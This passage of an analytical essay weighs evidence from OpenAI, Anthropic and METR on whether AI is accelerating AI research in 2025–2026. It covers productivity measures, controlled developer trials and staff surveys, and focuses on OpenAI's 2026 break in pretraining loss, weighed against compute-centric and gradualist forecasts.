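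OpenAI's agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which may achieve more or less than a person would in eight hours. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But its supply of chips grew a lot too, so agents can't account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures because the tasks that are hardest to automate will slow it down.

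The supervision figure comes closest to the automation share in the models, but it measures who does the work, and the tasks that AI finishes alone may not be the ones that were holding research back. At OpenAI, high-level planning remains a tiny fraction of what agents produce. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

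Anthropic also gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has, so it doesn't carry over to real training runs.

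In another experiment, agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. However, people chose the problem and designed the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The transfer problem slightly supports gradualists who doubt that small experiments predict what works at scale.

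Anthropic's test of research judgement is harder to interpret because the results depend heavily on whether the researcher had chosen well. The company found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's step better than the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' steps were rated better only about 20% of the time.

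### Trials with and without AI

METR ran the best-known controlled trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers brought 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust the staff surveys discussed below.

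In August 2025, METR started a second trial with more developers and newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers from the first trial and 4% less among new recruits, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR (2026) concluded in February that these data were unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial misses the biggest speed-ups.

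Developers in the trial also held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents at once. If a developer's three agents each finish a task in the same hour, timing each task separately records three hours instead of one. METR therefore thinks that recent models speed up developers materially, and by more than its raw data suggest, but it can't say by how much.

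In November 2026, METR's research notes described a pilot that gets around the refusals by having everyone use AI. Each participant has eight hours of human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigns them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. A trial like this can show whether better models make researchers more productive, which is the least known link in the feedback loop.

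### What staff estimates and code output imply

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the report's staff survey was little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

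METR (2026) also ran its own survey, published in May, which asked about the speed and value of work separately. The median answers were that AI increased speed about 3 times and value only 1.4 to 2 times. An example from Anthropic shows why the two differ. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on those fixes without AI, so they were worth far less to the company than four years of labour.

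In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa started from the code instead. He argued that an eightfold rise implies that individual researchers have become more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. Suppose researchers spent half their time on coding before AI, and output depends equally on coding and on everything else. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by:

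8^0.5 = 2.83

Other assumptions about how easily code can replace the other work give values between 2.75 and 2.91. If AI mainly speeds up low-stakes code, the range falls to 2.33 to 2.66.

The argument depends on whether a line of AI code is as useful as a line of human code. If Claude needs twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing, useful code has risen only fourfold, and the same formula gives exactly 2.

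The figures are also hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck, in which code is useful only in fixed proportion to other work. Even if AI meant that coding took no time, researchers could spend at most twice as long on everything else, so they could use only twice as much code. If they merge eight times as much, either code can partly replace other work or most of the extra code adds little. One reader of Kwa's note described a version of the second possibility, in which teams test more ideas because testing is easier, but each idea is no more likely to be good.

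Researchers also disagree about how much AI progress speeds up when staff work faster. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that progress would double if research labour went about 5 times as fast, and says the AI Futures Model would put this at about 8 times. Anthropic thought doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40 times if the fourfold gain in the survey was right. Greenblatt doubted the survey because a true fourfold gain would have nearly doubled the pace of AI progress, and he didn't think that had happened.

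### Has discovery accelerated?

If AI makes research faster, discoveries should come faster too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected public records from three areas and looked for a change in pace around January 2026.

Disclosures of security flaws accelerated the most. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. OpenSSL, an encryption library, disclosed 6 in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Many of the new flaws are minor. In cURL's records, 12 of the 15 flaws linked to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew by 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number disclosed grew by 45%.

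The evidence from mathematics was more mixed. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to a large preprint server rose from 377 to 743 between January and July, but that only measures activity. METR also checked well-known lists of open problems and found only three that AI had helped solve in 2026, which it called weak evidence. The case became much stronger in November, when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

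The records closest to AI research, which track improvements in algorithms, showed no clear acceleration. METR looked at seven of them, including two contests to train small models quickly, a chess program and the theoretical number of operations needed to multiply matrices. The matrix record has since improved sharply. Since 2010, mathematicians had lowered the exponent that describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it to 2.25, about fifty times as much progress in one step. That is a mathematical breakthrough, but it won't necessarily make training AI systems cheaper.

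The flat records are weak evidence for the gradualist view, because a small speed-up would hardly show in them. The chess program Stockfish gains about 50 rating points a year from better software. If AI made that work 1.35 times as fast, the gain would rise to about 67 points, and the difference could easily go unnoticed in seven months of data. METR also notes that companies may keep their best algorithmic discoveries secret, and that people may simply have spent more money on using AI to find security flaws.

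METR looked more closely at one of the training contests, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which anybody can submit changes that train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in less time on the same hardware. In an April entry in its *Notes*, METR classified 77 records by how deep the idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas produced about 21-fold of a 31-fold speed-up, so most of the progress came from the kind of incremental work that agents should take over early. Yet by August only five of the contributions credited AI, and they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

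METR then let agents attempt the contest alone. Interviews with two regular contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. METR ran six agents, spending more than $10,000 on the longer runs, and estimated that people would start to do better at a budget between $0 and $3,000. The best agents therefore improved the result only about as much as people would with that budget. The improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real but modest gains.

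Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, which fits the gradualist view that research needs chips as well as thought. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, but that a more careful setup wouldn't change the result much. Anthropic saw a much larger gain, 52-fold, on similar code, but its starting code had easy improvements left in it, whereas people had been competing to improve NanoGPT for almost two years. METR's test also excluded people working with agents, which is how most AI research happens.

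### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

The most direct measurement of progress inside a company comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about fifteen people and saw internal data on benchmarks, chips and staff numbers. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and falls to 1.4 if the data include models from all developers.

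METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to take this largely on trust. The acceleration would not show up in a chart of released models. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump at Mythos could explain the public scores, but not the scores of the unreleased models that METR saw.

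Measurements like this have wide margins of error, and companies may describe them in ways that make a threshold seem further off. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used a private version of that document to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling that AI plausibly caused as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

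Cotra uses METR's result to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, which she puts at 4 to 9 times after allowing for some uncertainty about the acceleration. She raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. If both figures are roughly right, Anthropic greatly overestimated the uplift needed to double the pace of progress, which it had put at ten times the uplift it had seen.

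Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of that acceleration AI caused. He argues that a company whose researchers become faster will buy more compute for their experiments, and that this compute explains some of the speedup. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute for experiments is a separate input.

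Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If only labour grows, it must rise 3.5-fold to double the pace. If compute for experiments grows equally, doubling both is enough, and doubling labour alone would have made progress 1.46 times as fast. AI would then have caused slightly less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation.

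### Do the figures fit the forecasts?

To compare these results with the forecasts, we need to know how much AI sped up software progress. If Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software used to supply between half and two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, AI made software progress about 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast. This assumes that each extra index point always takes the same proportional increase in effective compute.

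The forecast depends on the automation share, and Anthropic's figures allow very different estimates of it. The table gives the speed-up under the simple formula, which ignores experiments, and with a sigma of 0.7, the value Erdil and Barnett use.

| Estimate of the automation share | Share | Speed-up, simple formula | Speed-up, sigma 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 26% | 1.35 | 1.2 |
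| AI does 80% of coding, and coding is half of research | 40% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| AI's share of code is also its share of research | 80% | 5 | 2.0 |

A speed-up of 2.1 to 2.4 would require AI to do 52% to 59% of the research under the simple formula, or 84% to 90% with a sigma of 0.7. Both are possible, because nobody has published the true share. If the share were 26%, research would have sped up more than either formula allows. That would be odd, especially as the share was only 1% in March and METR's figure covers the whole year to October. AI probably also speeds up tasks that people still supervise closely, which are not included in the 26%.

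If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, AI made software progress less than 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast. The simple formula gives a speedup of 1.7 to 1.9 times at an automation share of 40–47%, so his correction changes the estimate but doesn't show which forecast is better.

An eightfold rise in code led to roughly a doubling in the pace of progress. Gradualists can point to this gap, but compute-centric models also predict it while AI does only part of the research. The doubling counts against gradualists who expected bottlenecks to absorb nearly all of the gain, but not against those who only expect experiments to slow research down later.

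The speedup also surprised some compute-centric forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold this year. The surprise is a reason for anyone who expected so little to raise their estimate of how much AI already helps, whichever view they hold. But it doesn't show that the speedup will sustain itself. Chan and colleagues judged in September that the gains were still below the threshold for that, though approaching it.

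## What does the 2026 break in pretraining loss show?

In early 2026, while AI was taking over much of the coding at the leading AI companies, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster than before. A compute-centric forecaster might see this as the first clear effect of AI speeding up its own development. But other things changed at OpenAI around the same time, and most of them fit the gradualist view equally well.

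### What OpenAI published

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss on "chocolate" is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, without the minus sign. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of this number over every token in the test. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

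OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). They cover 13 base models, which have finished pretraining but not the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI tested all of them on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. The table gives the values that 日本時事新聞 took from OpenAI's chart in *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026). The last model listed is unreleased.

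| Date | Model | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.902 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | 0.871 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
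| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.732 |

Loss fell by 0.025 in the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then by 0.127 in the next 11. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR two days after OpenAI released the figures, fits two straight lines to the 13 base models, leaving out the internal one. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and the second falls by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as steep. Only five models lie on the steep part, so the ratio is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gets ratios from 4 to 10 depending on how it fits the trend.

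The break is more surprising than the ratio suggests, because loss normally falls more slowly as models improve. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in effective compute removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above some floor. If the floor is 0.5, a model's loss is 0.9, and a year's growth in effective compute removes a tenth of the difference, loss falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third. For the curve to steepen as much as METR's fit implies, effective pretraining compute must have started growing about eight times as fast on a log scale, and faster still if there is a floor.

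### Why might the curve have bent?

**AI did more of the research.** This explanation would favour the compute-centric view, but even under compute-centric models, AI is unlikely to have caused the whole break. Under the simple formula for the research speed-up, AI would have to do about 88% of the research to make it eight times as fast. METR's results for Anthropic implied only 52–59%. The timing also fits poorly. The steep part begins in February, with models that OpenAI must have designed earlier, but OpenAI's agents ran for less than one workday per workday of human labour until June.

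Pachocki wrote in a footnote that most of the acceleration came from long-term research and investment in computing power, and only part of it from automation. He added that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. In a report OpenAI published four days before his post, staff who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra said that people had come up with all the ideas they considered important. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some staff had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a few said Codex had supplied an important insight.

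GPT-6 Astra, whose important ideas all came from people, accounts for the largest fall in the table for 2026, 0.045 in two months. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had more help from AI, lowered the loss by another 0.022 in the next two months. AI could still have helped people test their ideas sooner by writing code and running experiments. But if AI's help were the main cause of the break, the falls should probably have grown as that help increased.

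**One explanation is that two years of delayed progress arrived at once.** The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used its spare chips for a few larger runs in quick succession. Outside estimates put a very large training run at three to four months, so several partly overlapping runs would fit between Spud and the latest models. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

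The early figures suggest that such a backlog could be large enough to explain the entire 2026 fall. Loss fell by 7.4% in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Had it kept falling at that rate, it would have reached about 0.69 by November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, which that trend would have reached in the summer of 2025, so OpenAI could still be catching up with its earlier trend. This comparison relies on only two early models, and the step to GPT-4 may have been unusually large.

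**OpenAI used more computing power.** GPT-4.5, a larger model than its neighbours in the table, reached a loss in February 2025 that OpenAI's other base models did not match for a year. So the curve partly reflects how large a model OpenAI chose to release at each date. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute. If compute explains the break, the break should disappear from that plot.

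**The test may exaggerate the change.** Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The newsletter doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also switched tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, a model has fewer but harder predictions to make, which raises the average loss. If the same text took 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss on the old scale would be about 0.877, not 0.904. Correcting for this would make the earlier years look less flat, but a tokenizer change could explain the 2026 fall only if OpenAI switched again.

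The test also consists entirely of code. Raschka suggests that some recent gains may come from working out how much code to include in the training data, and a better mix for code would lower the loss on this test more than it improved the model in general. If AI wrote some of the test code, newer models might also predict it better because they had trained on similar code.

### How far the break should shift belief

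The numbers below are rough guesses at how likely each explanation was to produce a break this large in 2026, judged as if we had not yet seen OpenAI's figures. Each row treats one explanation as the main cause.

| Main cause | What it predicts next | Chance under the compute-centric view | Chance under the gradualist view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-driven research | Loss keeps falling fast, or faster, without a matching rise in staff and chips; other companies show the same break | 5% | 1% |
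| Backlog of research and scale-up | The fall slows when OpenAI has caught up; companies that never stalled show little or no break | 10% | 10% |
| More computing power | Loss follows the growth of training runs and slows when they stop growing quickly | 6% | 6% |
| Peculiarities of the test | The break shrinks on other text | 4% | 4% |
| Total | | 25% | 21% |

The likelihood ratio is 25 to 21, or about 1.2, which would raise an undecided person's credence in the compute-centric view from 50% to 54%. The ratio is modest because the two views differ in only one row, which is improbable even on the view it supports. Compute-centric models predict a speed-up of perhaps 1.3 to 2 times at the automation shares that seem plausible for early 2026, so they didn't predict this break either.

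Raising the 5% to 15% would give a ratio of about 1.7 and move an undecided person to 63%. If Pachocki were four times as likely to write his footnote when AI was a minor cause as when it was the main one, the ratio at the original 5% would fall from 1.2 to about 1.05. His word isn't conclusive, because a company that wants to avoid outside limits has a reason to play down automation, but he published the figures to argue for such limits.

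Learning what caused the break would matter far more than adjusting these guesses. If OpenAI proved that AI was the main cause, the ratio would be 5, and the undecided person should move to 83%. If OpenAI proved that it wasn't, the ratio would be 1, and they should stay at 50%. Even proof that AI was the main cause would count mainly against gradualists who expect a chip shortage to hold AI back, because someone who expects research to speed up and then fade as ideas run out could accept it.

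### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss curve is useful here because OpenAI's backlog shouldn't affect its competitors. Kaplan (2026) published the curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The two companies used different test data, so the levels of their curves can't be compared, but the shapes can be, at least roughly.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the loss values. Loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It was 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 that autumn. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loss of released models has fallen by about 0.025 a year, roughly 1.4 times the earlier pace.

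Loss fell faster across Anthropic's three unreleased models, from 0.238 in August to 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. That is an annual rate of about 0.052, nearly three times the early pace, but three points in three months are weak evidence. Plotting these models on the same line as released ones would also be misleading, because any curve that switches from release dates to internal dates near its end will bend downwards there. The August internal model, for example, already had almost the same loss as Claude Fable 5.2, which customers received later.

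Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's curve had been so flat beforehand. This supports a mixture of explanations. Anthropic's staff use AI at least as heavily as OpenAI's, so if AI had caused most of a sevenfold break at OpenAI, a similar one should have appeared at Anthropic. A change of up to threefold at Anthropic is consistent with AI having helped at both companies and something specific to OpenAI accounting for the rest.

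Larger training runs don't explain Anthropic's progress well. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and in many cases far fewer. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 calculations in one run, although it would still need a great many chips for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. His account fits the fast software progress a compute-centric forecaster would expect, but it doesn't show whether people or AI made the improvements.

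### Why the capability indices did not bend

If OpenAI's models were improving seven times as fast in every respect, broad measures of capability should also have started rising faster. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor the similar METR Capability Index shows a break at the corresponding time.

Capability had already stopped tracking pretraining loss before 2026. The table uses the scores 机器之心 reports for Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Losses are comparable only within each company.

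| Model | Loss | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, because OpenAI had added large-scale reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 and scored 12 points less. This is Kaplan's main reservation about using loss to limit AI development. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

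The same figures show that a break in loss need not produce a break in the index. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points in 11 months while loss hardly changed. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 27 points in 19 months while loss fell by 0.141. The index rose no faster while loss was falling quickly, and if anything a little slower.

On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation, which METR labels as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. A model's benchmark score depends partly on its base model and partly on how well it uses extra output tokens, for example to reason at length, check its work or try again. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so a company can raise its scores by improving either one. If they are right, OpenAI's gains in 2024 and early 2025 would have come mostly from better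 use of tokens, and its gains in 2026 more from better base models. Its scores could therefore keep rising in a straight line even though the main source of the gains changed.

If this hypothesis is right, the break in loss is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it looks. The hypothesis would fail if OpenAI combined its new base models with equally rapid gains in the use of tokens, in which case OpenAI's index scores should start to rise faster.

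The blogger nostalgebraist makes a related argument about the index itself in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024, so nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's was simply the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later.

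METR, which saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. But the pattern weakens the case for treating the two breaks as two signs of a feedback loop, because delayed reinforcement learning at Anthropic and delayed pretraining at OpenAI would each produce a burst of catch-up progress even if AI did no research.

### What would identify the cause

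The most useful additional figure would be the training compute of each model on OpenAI's curve, which economists could use to subtract the effect of larger runs and see how much of the break remains. Loss on several other kinds of text, including prose written before any of the models existed, would show whether the improvement is peculiar to OpenAI's code. The start date of each training run would show whether OpenAI was releasing a queue of overlapping projects. The company could also retrain a small model with its 2024 methods and add the later improvements one at a time, recording who or what had proposed each one. This experiment would bear most directly on the dispute, since the other evidence could only rule out rival explanations.

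Pachocki has made a forecast that can be checked against future models. In OpenAI's internal tests on unsolved mathematical problems, groundbreaking results began to appear with a model whose loss was about 0.76. He thinks pretraining research could conceivably see "a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances as soon as 2027. He also expects further transformative abilities as loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, which is similar to what the abrupt-jump view has always claimed about smooth curves.

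The date when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.70 gives a simple test of whether the recent pace is continuing. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, the loss would reach 0.70 in February 2027 if the recent slope continues. If OpenAI has used up a backlog and returns to the 7.4% annual decline of its early models, it would take until about June. At the slow pace of 2022–2025, it would take until spring 2028. Reaching 0.70 before February would suggest further acceleration. But February and June are only about one training run apart, so a single model couldn't reliably distinguish the first two cases.

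Companies may also decide to slow down. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to stop at each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A flat stretch in loss under such a policy would not be evidence for the gradualist view. Limits based on loss would also make it less trustworthy. Kaplan points out that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how it adjusts the learning rate late in training, without weakening the final product.

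A limit could even produce another break like the one in 2026. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Kaplan's objections, one of which is that companies might spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. If they did, the improvements would accumulate while pretraining was paused, and loss would drop steeply once it resumed, whether or not AI had done any of the research.
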